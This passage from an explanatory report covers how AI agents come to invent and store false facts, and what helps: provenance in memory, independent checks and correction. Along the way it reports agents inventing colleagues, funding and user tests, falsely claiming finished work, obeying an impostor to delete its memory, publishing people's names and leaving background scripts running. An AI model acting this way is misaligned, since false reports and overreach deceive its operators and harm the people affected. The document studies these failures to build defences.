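| True | 1,980 | 99 | 1,881 |
| Total | 2,000 | 117 | 1,883 |

Only 18 of the 117 alerts, or 15%, are correct. In general, if a share *b* of the claims is invented, and the detector flags a share *d* of the inventions and a share *f* of the true claims, the share of correct alerts is

*bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alert needs almost four hours to find 18 inventions, and may well have stopped reading carefully by then. Catching all 20 inventions instead of 18 would barely help. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave about 20 false alarms, and nearly half of the alerts would then be correct.

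This helps explain why Anthropic designed its search for false reports in training to flag only clear cases. If the true rate were 0.18%, the detector in the example would find about three false reports in 2,000 episodes and raise about 100 false alarms.

An operator can also raise the share of correct alerts by choosing which claims to check. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 claims come shortly after a failed tool call or a missing reply, and these 200 include 10 of the 20 inventions. The same detector, used only on these claims, gives nine correct alerts and nine or ten false ones. The other ten inventions go unchecked, so the operator should also check a random sample of the remaining claims to see whether most inventions do follow failed calls and missing replies.

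The choice of which claims to check should depend on how much harm a false claim could do, as well as how likely it is to be false. A claim that the agent has approval to delete or publish something, or to spend money, needs a check every time, because one mistake can be worse than many unnecessary lookups. The harness can hold the action until it finds the approval in a record that the agent could not have written. The next most urgent claims to check are those the agent is about to write to its memory store, because later sessions will read them as facts.

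The next things to check are new people, accounts and files. The program has to check each one only when it first appears, since it can link later mentions to the same record. At Claudius's shop, comparing each new name with a list of Andon Labs' staff would have raised an alert the first time the agent mentioned Sarah.

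## Keeping false facts out of an agent's memory

A false statement in an agent's memory store can resurface every time the agent looks something up. The journalist Evan Ratliff saw this happen at HurumoAI, a start-up he founded in the summer of 2025 with AI agents as his co-founders and employees. Each agent had its own memory. The chief executive, an agent named Kyle Law, had a Google document called "Kyle's memory".

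### How Kyle Law got a past

Ratliff had given Kyle only a short description of someone with a technical background who was thinking about co-founding a company. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he recalls phoning Kyle and asking it to tell him more about itself. Kyle made up an answer, saying that it had gone to Stanford and worked at two start-ups, one of them in financial technology. The answer went into the document, which Kyle consulted in later conversations, and each time Kyle repeated the story, the document gained another copy. By early 2026 the document was about 300 pages long.

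Kyle made up the Stanford detail in response to Ratliff's question, and that first answer was arguably just role play, since Ratliff had asked a model to be a start-up founder. By the time of the later answers, the document listed Stanford as part of Kyle's history, with no sign that Kyle had made it up, so a new session that relied on the document was making an honest mistake.

Some of the material came from Ratliff, who told Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?* that he had written something in Kyle's description about getting up at six and checking the markets. Kyle began to introduce itself as "a real rise and grind guy", and soon mentioned this all the time, because every part of the document it read contained an example. The number of entries showed only how often Kyle had said something, but Kyle treated it as evidence that the statement was true.

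Strangers could add to the document too. If someone wrote to Kyle about a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would agree and make up details, such as where they had eaten, and the trip would go into its memory. Ratliff says the agents fell for this every time.

The agents also invented things that role play does not explain. They phoned Ratliff with reports of user testing that nobody had done. According to the trade publication R&D World, Kyle claimed the company had raised a seven-figure investment, when it had raised nothing. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimates that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. This is one employer's impression, and he often switched models, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

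Doing without a memory would not have worked either. Before the agents had these documents, another agent, Megan Flores, forgot the company's name between conversations and suggested "DataSync" as if no name had been chosen. The documents fixed that, though the agents still made up an answer when they failed to find the right entry. But the documents recorded what an agent had said in the same way as what it had done. The entry about Stanford was good evidence only that Kyle had said it went there.

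### Where a note loses its source and its doubt

Kyle sounded certain from the start, but many false notes begin as something a person mentioned in passing. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Alex Kwon followed such remarks through mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to extract lasting facts from conversations. The remarks concerned Alice, a fictional employee. Her real access level was "viewer", the lowest of four, below editor, admin and owner. The first four steps below follow Kwon's experiment, and the fifth shows what could easily happen next:

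1. Writing: a user complains about a broken coffee machine and adds that "Alice made admin last Friday".
2. Consolidation: mem0 stores the sentence "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." It leaves out who said so and that it was an aside. Had the user said "I think", those words could have disappeared here as well.
3. Retrieval: in a later session, Alice asks for access to something. The harness searches for notes about her and finds this one.
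4. Action: the agent reads that Alice is an admin and grants the request.
5. Rewriting: the agent records that it gave access to Alice, an admin. The store now contains two notes that seem to confirm each other, although both go back to the same remark.

The second step causes the problem because later steps use only the note. Kwon also checked whether the search was the cause. Memory stores convert each note into a list of numbers and look for notes with similar numbers. A simple classifier could detect from these numbers whether a sentence was hedged with words of doubt such as "probably". The search gave this difference little weight, but it was the model rewriting the conversation that removed the hedge.

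A note that was true when written can also become false later. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice had been promoted but then lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the user mentioned the change in the same session, both products updated the note and the agent wrongly granted no requests.

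False notes tend to persist as a model repeatedly rewrites its own memory, a tendency *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias". *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in an agent's memory and traced them to its answers. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted values remained. The errors raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record.

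An operator who sees only a wrong answer can't tell which step went wrong. *HaluMem* (2025) is a benchmark that scores extraction, updating and answering separately, by comparing what the system did at each stage with what it should have done. An operator can do something similar on a small scale by checking a sample of new notes against the conversations they came from. The model may also be able to help. In the *MemDoctor* experiment, the model was told that an answer was wrong and had up to five attempts to find the cause. It identified the right stage in 67% of 247 planted failures.

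### Confident wording and named sources

Kwon reports that mem0 and LangMem turned every casual remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement of fact, while a third store, which kept each message word for word, did this to none of them. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score counted a note as flat if it didn't mention a speaker, and the word-for-word store put "user:" in front of every message, so it was almost certain to pass. Kwon also calls the remarks hedged, but none of the five listed wordings contains a word of doubt.

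Kwon's test of another product, Zep, gives better evidence that doubt is lost when claims are stored. Kwon gave Zep claims about 12 people. It never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it stored 11 of the 12 rumours as flat facts. It also dropped the speaker from all 12 claims that named one.

Kwon then skipped the memory products and gave five models the false claim directly, in different wordings, to see which wordings they would act on. The table shows how often each model gave Alice access she should not have had.

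| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
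| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure recurs because it depends on the mix of requests. Given a confident note, the models granted everything an admin may have and refused only what requires an owner. Doubtful wording changed the results a lot, but naming a source barely did, even though an ordinary user is a much weaker authority on access rights than an official system. All three models tested also refused Alice's legitimate requests when she really was an admin but a confident note said she was only a viewer.

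Some words that express doubt had little effect. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like "Alice is an admin". When explaining why they granted these requests, GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases but still granted the request. This may be partly a weakness of older or smaller models, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 almost always refused to act on hearsay.

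One remedy is to label doubtful notes as unverified. With an unlabelled note, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests in this version of the test. Adding the label cut this to 18% for Sonnet and 33% for Haiku, but only to 71% for Llama, and it had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the note was true, the label led Haiku to refer 74% of requests to someone else, even though Haiku had the information to decide them.

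A stronger instruction, that the note was unreliable and the agent must not trust it, stopped the wrong grants in all five models. But the agents then referred every request even when the note was correct, so an operator would gain nothing from having them.

Giving the agent a second source worked. Kwon added a staff directory with Alice's real access level, and the three models tested with it made the right decision every time, even without a warning about the note. The directory was always right, though, so this doesn't show what happens when the second source is also out of date.

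Kwon also told the model that writes the notes to keep any hedge and "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". When the notes came from hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10% and referrals rose from 35% to 70%. Confident statements were still recorded as confident, and the agent could still use those notes. Most operators could easily make this change today. It would not have helped with Kyle, who never expressed any doubt about Stanford.

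These scenarios were small and hand-built, and they covered only decisions about access rights and budgets. Most tests used 5 to 16 scenarios. The results show that a rewritten note can mislead an agent, but not how often this happens at a real company.

### When an agent misreads its own failures

An agent can also fill its memory with mistaken accounts of its own work. In *Honest Lying*, Prakhar Dixit, Sadia Kamal and Tim Oates studied agents that used a method called Reflexion. These agents wrote comments on their failed attempts, called reflections, and reread them before trying again. Most of the data came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where the agent does tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. ALFWorld restates the task at the start of every attempt.

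Dixit, Kamal and Oates use "memory confabulation" for false beliefs that an agent writes into these comments and keeps acting on despite evidence against them. To find such beliefs automatically, they count a reflection *r* on a task *τ* as confabulated if it doesn't mention the object that the task is about:

obj(*τ*) ∉ *r*

They also wanted a warning sign that needs no knowledge of the task. The reflection repetition rate, or RRR, is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one:

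RRR = |{*r*ᵢ : *i* ≥ 1 and sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some *j* < *i*}| ÷ (|*M*| − 1)

Here *M* is the set of stored reflections, numbered from zero, and sim measures how similar two texts are, from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent has written five reflections. The second is new, the third has a similarity of 0.92 to the second, the fourth has a similarity of 0.88 to the third, and the fifth resembles none of the others. Two of the four reflections after the first are near copies, so the RRR is 2/4, or 0.5. The paper calls a memory "frozen" when its RRR is 0.5 or higher.

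The logs came from an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the 50 household tasks on which it wrote at least one reflection, 16 had a frozen memory. Those 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the others. None of the 121 reflections on them named the right object. On the task with the mug and the coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

The measure of confabulation is crude. It would count a reflection such as "I should have searched the drawers first" as confabulated for leaving out the mug, even though the reflection may be sensible. A reflection may also name the mug but get the cause of the failure wrong. Because 0 out of 121 is such an extreme result, a replication should also confirm that each reflection was matched to the right task.

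A high RRR gives an operator a reason to read an agent's notes, but it shows only that the agent is repeating itself, not that the notes are wrong. When Dixit and his colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with the newer GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, yet the average RRR was still 0.53. RRR is also linked to slow progress partly because an agent that fails more often writes more reflections and so has more earlier ones to repeat.

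To test whether the false notes did harm, the researchers ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two of the tasks on the first attempt, though they had taken it seven and eight attempts with its memory. It failed each of the other 14 ten times in a row even without the notes, so the notes can't have been the only obstacle. The evidence that false memories caused failure therefore comes from two tasks, both of which involved examining something under a lamp.

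In the proposed remedy, a program does part of the diagnosis instead of the model. The program searches the log for actions for which the simulation returned "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating. It then gives the model the task and a list of these failures, and asks it to explain them without inventing its own interpretation. With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks.

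The first of these gains is partly automatic, since the new prompt names the object and the model could just copy the name. The agent had also solved two tasks with no memory, so the better notes added only one. In that task, the agent had been following a search plan for a differently arranged room, and the list of failures seems to have made it look elsewhere. The comparison with the original memory is hard to interpret because the paper counts none of the 16 tasks as solved within ten attempts, but lists 12 of them as having taken nine or fewer.

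In a second test, the agent solved two of four programming problems before the change and two after it, with only one problem in common.

Recording the specific cause of a failure is a sensible fix, though the evidence for it is thin. Frozen memories were most common in a shopping task (55 of 67 cases), where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and least common in programming (4 of 23), where tests show exactly what failed. The tasks also differ in other ways. But an agent that learns only that its outreach campaign failed has to guess why, and it writes the guess in its notes. It has much less to guess if the harness records that the mail server rejected 40 addresses.

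### Storing the evidence with the note

Several research groups have built memory stores that record provenance, meaning where each note came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that a note should also record when it was valid, whether it conflicts with other notes, and what the agent later did because of it. Keeping all this takes space and time, and researchers have measured how much for some of the new systems.

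*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, which keeps one layer of short summaries and another of pages that hold the complete conversation and can't be changed. Each summary links to the pages it came from. When a question arrives, a small model called a router reads the relevant summaries and decides whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the original pages.

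On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the system answered 75.5% correctly from summaries alone and 87.3% when it always went back to the originals. With the router it reached 85.1%, and the average time per question fell from 17.2 to 6.8 seconds. Zhu and colleagues report that it also read 54% fewer tokens than when it always used the originals, but the saving is 46% when the tokens the router reads are included. The links between summaries and pages added 1.5 percentage points to the overall score, and 4.2 points on the questions for which the system opened the originals.

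TierMem is designed for summaries that leave something out. Its router goes back to the original when a summary seems incomplete. "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026" seems complete even if it is false, so the system would probably never follow the link to the original. Even among the questions it was trained to catch, the router missed 28%.

Other systems protect the record in similar ways. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) permanently stores the source text before extracting any facts from it, then checks each fact against the source. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a store that keeps every old belief and adds each new one with its date and evidence, so an agent can tell a correction from what it corrected. If Alice's demotion had reached such a store, an agent could have seen both events in order.

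Joshi reports 90.2% on LoCoMo, but small differences on this benchmark mean little because scores depend heavily on the grading method. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the same answers scored 60 out of 100 when graded by a language model told to accept any wording, and 32 on a strict count of matching words. The benchmark also mostly tests whether a system remembers what people said, so a memory store could get a perfect score and still keep everything Kyle made up.

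### Letting the source decide how much a note counts

Singh also tested a store that calculates how far to trust each statement. At first a language model judged this from the wording. Doubtful statements got low scores, but a false claim phrased as "confirmed" and "verified" scored 0.96 out of 1. Singh therefore added a limit that depends on where the statement came from:

trust = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

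If web pages have a limit of 0.2, even a confident claim from a web page gets only 0.2. In a simulation, four statements from a trusted source established a fact, and then up to 50 false ones arrived from a source with a limit of 0.2. The store kept the original fact throughout. A store that followed the majority had switched to the false version by the time ten false statements had arrived.

This is consistent with Kwon, whose models ignored the source of a note. In Kwon's test the source was just more text for the model to read, while Singh's program uses it in a calculation that the model can't override. The harness therefore has to record the source, because an agent that filled it in could write "system of record" whether or not that was true.

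The limit can lower accuracy, because a low-trust source is sometimes right. When Singh sent true corrections through one, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The store also fails if a false claim passes through a trusted channel. In the simulation, a claim from a web page that came back through a trusted tool got the tool's higher rating and always succeeded. An agent's own notes can have the same effect, because a rumour from the web looks like the agent's knowledge once the agent has written it down. To prevent this, the system has to keep the lowest trust rating through every summary. This worked in Singh's simulation, but Singh did not build it and considers it the hardest part of the defence.

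Labels recording where notes came from must also be related to whether the notes are true. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that repeatedly answer questions from a store and write their answers back into it, and found that labels without this relationship changed nothing. For example, labelling which of five agents wrote a note doesn't help if all five are equally likely to invent things.

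They also tried a filter that admitted new notes only if they were consistent with those already stored. Most of the stored notes were already false, so the filter mainly admitted more false ones and made the problem worse, until about 99% of the store was false. The filter would have had the same problem with Kyle's document, since any new mention of Stanford agreed with all the old ones. The same amount of checking against the truth helped more early in an agent's life than later. The numbers depend on how the simulated agents chose which notes to read, so they are unlikely to apply to a working agent.

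### What to store and what to act on

These results suggest that each note should quote the original words, give their date and author, and link to the log. The table shows how such notes might look for Alice's promotion and for the user testing that Ratliff's agents invented.

| Field | Alice's promotion | User testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A user said that Alice had become an admin | An agent said that the team had tested the app |
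| Original words | The user's sentence | The agent's sentence on the phone |
| Author, filled in by the harness | User | Agent |
| Date | Date of the message | Date of the call |
| Evidence | The user's message only | None |
| Use | Check the staff directory before granting access | Don't report as work done |

The two claims in the table begin with "A user said" and "An agent said" because tentative wording within a sentence affected most of the models Kwon tested, while a label beside a confident sentence had little effect. Only Haiku clearly became more careful when a note named a user as its source, so the last row matters more than the wording of the first. The harness should enforce that last row for anything risky.

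An operator should also store what the agent observed separately from what it concluded. The operator can check "I wrote to three suppliers and one replied" against the mailbox, but "the suppliers aren't interested" is an interpretation that may be wrong even if the first sentence is true. The agent's own earlier statements belong with the conclusions, even when they are stored word for word. Under that rule, Kyle's statement about his degree would have been stored as a conclusion.

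There is some evidence that agents do better when they don't keep their conclusions at all. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a design that stores only what the agent did and how it turned out. For each new task, the agent can work out fresh advice from these records, and it throws the advice away afterwards. They compared this with three other kinds of memory, using three models on household, shopping and science tasks. Averaged over all nine combinations, the results were:

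| What the agent keeps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Records only, with temporary advice | 60% |
| Records only | 54% |
| Advice only | 49% |
| Records and advice | 49% |

Keeping the advice as well as the records gave worse results than keeping the records alone. The design with temporary advice also used the fewest model calls on average. It doesn't remove every error, because bad advice affects what the agent does, and those actions stay in the records it uses to form its next advice. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". Deleting a false note may therefore not be enough, since the agent can derive it again from what it did while it believed the note. The tests measured skill at short tasks, so they don't directly show how many false facts such a memory would keep out of a business.

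An agent also needs to keep some conclusions. If it had to work out its company's name from the records every morning, it would be slow and might get the name wrong. The operator can write such facts in a read-only note, and can do the same for the agent's character. If the role requires a past, the operator can supply one and mark it as fiction, so the agent has less to invent when someone asks.

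Finally, a single note should not be enough for an act with serious consequences. Before granting access, spending money or telling an investor how much the company has raised, the agent needs a second source, such as the staff directory or the bank account. Another note doesn't count if it comes from the same remark, which a program can check by following the links to the log. If there is no second source, the agent has to ask a person. An agent that did this for every note would behave like the agents in Kwon's test that referred everything, so the operator has to decide in advance which acts need a second source.

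## Checking beliefs against the environment and correcting false ones

An agent with excellent notes can still be wrong about its situation, because files move, orders fall through and some of its beliefs were never written down. The remedy is to check the environment before and while acting, when a result comes back, and before reporting that the work is done.

### Before and during an action

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents that had email, a group chat, storage and control of their own computers. In one of the better exchanges, an agent called Doug explained to another, Mira, how to download research papers, assuming that Mira's computer had a web browser. Mira checked and found none. It then tried a direct download, noticed that the file was only 1.9 kilobytes, and discovered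 that the website had sent a CAPTCHA instead of the paper. Similarly, o3 would have found out that it had no phone if it had tried to place a call.

Checking a belief only helps if the agent checks in the right place. A researcher had emailed a made-up password to another agent, Ash, and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup and announced that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. Ash may have misunderstood where email is stored rather than invented the deletion, but checking the provider's mailbox would have exposed the false claim in either case.

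The harness can catch other errors by refusing calls to tools and recipients that don't exist or that the agent isn't allowed to use. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, gave seven models access to a real data service with storage at several sites. The agents had five tools, and the harness blocked all 117 attempts to use anything else. More than half of these attempts were calls to a real operation that offered another way to place files, so the figure doesn't show how often agents invent tools.

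Wrong recipients are harder to catch. Some models gave a storage site's everyday name where the service required an internal identifier. The service accepted the call without reporting a problem, but the file never moved. A harness with a list of valid identifiers could have rejected the call at once.

An invented email address can look valid, so a harness could accept only addresses that appear in a message the agent received, a web page it opened or a directory. It would reject addresses that appear only in the agent's notes. This would probably have stopped most of the Village's emails to charities and journalists, but it would also block a real address that a customer gave over the phone.

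The harness should identify people by their accounts rather than their names. When a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the account number was different and refused his requests. The researcher then opened a new private chat under the same false name, where Ash accepted him as its owner and deleted its memory files on his orders.

### When a call fails

Explicit failure messages did little to prevent false claims of success in an experiment with simulated robots, so returning an explicit error instead of an empty result may not stop Claude Code from inventing output after cancelled calls. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents control simulated robot arms, and in one comparison the harness reported each failed grasp or placement to the agent. The agent claimed to have finished in 14 of 16 failed episodes without these messages and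 in 13 of 16 with them.

The numbers are very small, and the messages were about single movements. A robot can grip and release every block correctly and still build the wrong house. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether it helps to replace a blank result with "this command did not run". Making that change takes little effort and at least removes a gap that the model might fill.

Agents may also need an easy way to admit failure. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot test, the agent ends a task by stating in a field whether it succeeded. OpenAI's Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two systems using Claude Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8%. In the main results from Bai and colleagues, Codex with GPT-6 Astra claimed completion in 70.9% of failed episodes and Claude Code with Opus 5.5 in 82.1%. The field may not explain the gap, because the tasks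 differed and the agents in the Bai study could also give up. An operator can add such a field in a few minutes and see whether it helps.

### Confirming the outcome from the system itself

Orzechowski and colleagues asked agents to copy a file to another site and confirm that it had arrived. The file missed the 30-second deadline in 23 of 56 trials, and the agents reported 21 of those 23 transfers as complete. In 20 of the 21, the agent had checked something before reporting. Six times the agent saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway. In other cases it checked the wrong thing, such as a notice that the service had accepted the transfer, or the total size of the folder containing the file. A few files did arrive, but after the deadline.

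Telling an agent to "verify before reporting" is not enough. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed agent runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. The agents had to devise their own tests of success because no harness gave them the real one.

Orzechowski and colleagues compared four common ways of deciding that a task is done, for copying and for deleting a file from every site:

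| Basis for accepting the work | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Good copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No error or alarm from the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Another model's reading of the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The model that read transcripts accepted no bad work, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the service once worked well for copies but badly for deletions, perhaps because a file can disappear from the listing before every site has erased its data.

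Their own method takes the decision away from the agent:

1. Before the task starts, the operator writes down a condition that a program can test, such as "the file at site B has the same number of bytes as the original", and a deadline.
2. The agent does the work.
3. A separate program, whose results the agent can't see, reads the service every three seconds until the deadline.
4. If the condition holds in time, the harness releases the agent's report. If not, the program waits longer or restarts the agent with the correct target, and then checks again. After a few rounds it records the task as unverified.

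In 112 copying trials, half of them with an artificial delay that made the deadline impossible to meet, the program eventually accepted 109 and recorded three as unverified. Later checks contradicted none of the 109. The method raised model costs by 5% to 17% for the two models whose bills the researchers could compare.

But the later checks tested the same condition, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed both times. File size is also unusually easy to test, whereas somebody has to ask a charity to confirm that it has adopted a tool.

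Telling the agent the exact condition also helped, cutting failures from 23 to 8 in 56 trials. But the agents still reported six of those eight failures as complete, so it makes sense to give the agent the condition and keep the separate check.

### Writing down what the agent believes

These checks test one action or task at a time. An agent can also keep a running description of its whole situation and correct it after every observation. Decision theorists call this a belief state. In its exact form, it is a probability for each possible state of the world given everything that has happened so far:

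*b*(*s*) = *P*(the world is in state *s* | history)

No agent can list every state of an office or a shop, so *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a written approximation called Progression of States (PoS). It stores the things that matter to the task, their current condition and the relations between them. Each condition and relation has a source, a level of confidence and, where possible, supporting evidence. PoS also lists what the agent still has to find out and achieve.

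After each action, the agent proposes changes to this description. A second component, the Belief Sentinel, checks the description for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with what the agent has observed. The agent then revises its proposal and stores it. Such a system would have recorded o3's message as the source for the Village's 93 contacts, with no supporting evidence.

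PoS also watches for an agent that keeps working without getting anywhere. It calculates a health score over the last eight updates:

health = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

*P* is the share of open questions or goals that have stayed open throughout, *S* the share of updates without progress, and *R* a measure of how often the agent returns to an earlier belief. Suppose an agent has one open goal, finding a contact list, and makes no progress in seven of eight updates. If *R* is lower than *S*, the health score is 1 − 1 × 0.875 = 0.125. When the score is below 0.25, PoS prompts the agent to stop repeating itself and, if a question is blocking it, to look for evidence that would settle the question. Such a prompt could have helped the Village's agents, who spent four days on their search.

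Luo and colleagues tested PoS on household tasks, office tasks, computer faults and medical diagnoses. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the model Qwen3.7-Plus got right. The second column gives the best result among four other ways of managing an agent's memory.

| Task | Full history | Best other method | PoS | PoS without the Sentinel's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
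| Office | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| Computer faults | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| Medical diagnosis | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 |

With two stronger models, PoS's lead over the best other method shrank to about two points on household tasks but stayed near nine on computer faults. On computer faults, PoS used five times as many tokens as an agent that simply read its full history.

These scores measure success at the task, not how many facts the agent invented. They fell without the Sentinel, which suggests that its checks removed some harmful errors, but those errors could have been outdated facts or bad reasoning rather than inventions. The Sentinel also runs on the same model as the agent, so it may accept the same inventions as the agent. If the agent invents a colleague called Sarah who handles restocking, she contradicts nothing, so a check would catch the invention only by requiring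 evidence that she exists.

### What changed in Claudius's shop

Anthropic made many such changes at once in the second phase of its shop project. Besides newer models and rewritten instructions, Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser and a tool for creating payment links. The payment links may have removed a situation in which Claudius might invent a payment account, since customers no longer needed it to tell them where to send money.

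Claudius also had to follow procedures that required it to look up the price and delivery time before replying to a request. In the first phase, it had answered with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. Prices rose and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic, and Anthropic considers the requirement one of the most effective changes.

Weeks with a loss became rare, but a new manager agent, Seymour Cash, made only a limited contribution. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which is a reason not to rely on a second copy of an agent as its only supervisor.

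Anthropic also kept changing the setup, opened shops in other cities, and found that its staff were getting tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, so nobody can tell which change caused which result. The results cover sales and profits, so they don't show whether checking prices made Claudius less likely to invent a conversation.

### A treatment for patients

When prevention fails, somebody has to correct a false belief that the agent is already acting on. Doctors have the same problem. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports a trial with 20 patients in Granada who had been confabulating for at least three months. All of them acted on their confabulations, for example by trying to leave for work.

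Ten patients had nine treatment sessions over three weeks. In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories and photographs from their own life, and tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. The patient also had to say whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item. The therapist then went through every error and showed the patient the original material again. The therapist also told patients, "If you do not remember, not answering is better than guessing." The other ten patients waited three weeks without treatment.

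On a test without feedback, the treated patients' confabulations fell from an average of 30.0 to 8.1, while those of patients waiting for treatment rose from 29.9 to 35.5. The treated patients' correct answers nearly doubled and they said "I don't know" about as often as before, so they hadn't just become silent. They also made half as many errors about where an item had come from. Relatives and therapists reported that nine of the ten stopped acting on confabulations. Five of the waiting patients had the treatment later and improved too.

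The effect is large, but the trial was small and not randomised. The hospital first assigned patients in turn and later by where they lived, and the therapist knew which group each patient was in. The waiting patients had no comparable sessions, so some of the benefit could have come from the attention. Only five patients came back for a later test.

The patients' memories remained poor after treatment, so better memory can't explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that the patients could still check their memories but didn't, because the first idea that came to mind felt certain. Repeated proof that they were wrong taught them to doubt that first idea. Relatives usually can't provide such proof, and patients answer them with new confabulations. The researchers think relatives can even make matters worse by contradicting patients occasionally.

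The patients kept their new habit after they went home. An agent can't learn in quite this way, because it carries over only what is in its notes and instructions. But the therapist's method of correcting every error and showing the patient the original is easy to copy.

### Telling, showing, editing and restarting

Simply telling agents that a belief is false has had mixed results, as it has with patients. The Village's agents kept looking for their contact list after several people had told them it never existed, and Claudius stopped claiming to be human only after inventing a meeting that explained the claim. But Seymour Cash dropped a plan to trade onion contracts once an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans them. It may have helped that Cash could look up the law, and that it was giving up a plan rather than a memory.

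An agent can give in to an objection without correcting a false belief. Ash published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered, and Ash kept offering more until it agreed to leave the chat server for good. It changed its mind as soon as its owner told it to stay. An agent that gives in this easily would probably also give up a true belief if someone objected strongly enough.

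The evidence for showing the agent a record is stronger. In Kwon's tests, agents with access to a staff directory ignored the false note about Alice every time. But the record has to be independent of whatever is in doubt. When a researcher emailed Doug and Mira to say that someone had stolen their owner's chat account, they messaged that account to ask whether this was true. The reply was that all was well, and they took this as proof. The account had not been stolen, but a thief would have given the same answer.

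Editing the memory store can leave the false fact in the current conversation. After a man complained, Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory files and assured him that the record was gone. Another researcher then found that Ash could still identify him, because the earlier messages were still in its context window. Conversely, Mira announced a "lesson learned" about suspicious requests, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry about it in its memory files, so the lesson might not carry over to a later session.

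A restart clears the conversation, and there is some evidence that a fresh context helps a model recognise failure. Bai and colleagues gave a new model session the last images that an agent had received before it falsely claimed success. The new session recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's cases and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the new session used the same model that had made the claim. The new session was also asked directly about the outcome, so the fresh context may not be the only reason it recognised these failures.

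Restarting an agent doesn't correct a false belief if the agent then reads the same false note. Wiping the notes as well doesn't guarantee success either, since the Reflexion agent still failed 14 of its 16 household tasks without them. The most sensible approach is to correct the notes first, restart the agent, and give it the record that shows what is true.

### Responding to a live incident

The following procedure is largely a matter of judgment, but evidence from incidents and experiments supports parts of it.

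1. **Stop every action that depends on the false fact.** The operator should do this through the harness, because asking the agent may not work. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who wrote. It had also once started two background scripts with no end condition, and scripts like these can keep running after a conversation stops. The operator therefore has to look for scheduled jobs, queued emails and pending payments too. These cases are evidence that a request to stop can fail. Which actions count as dependent is a judgment.

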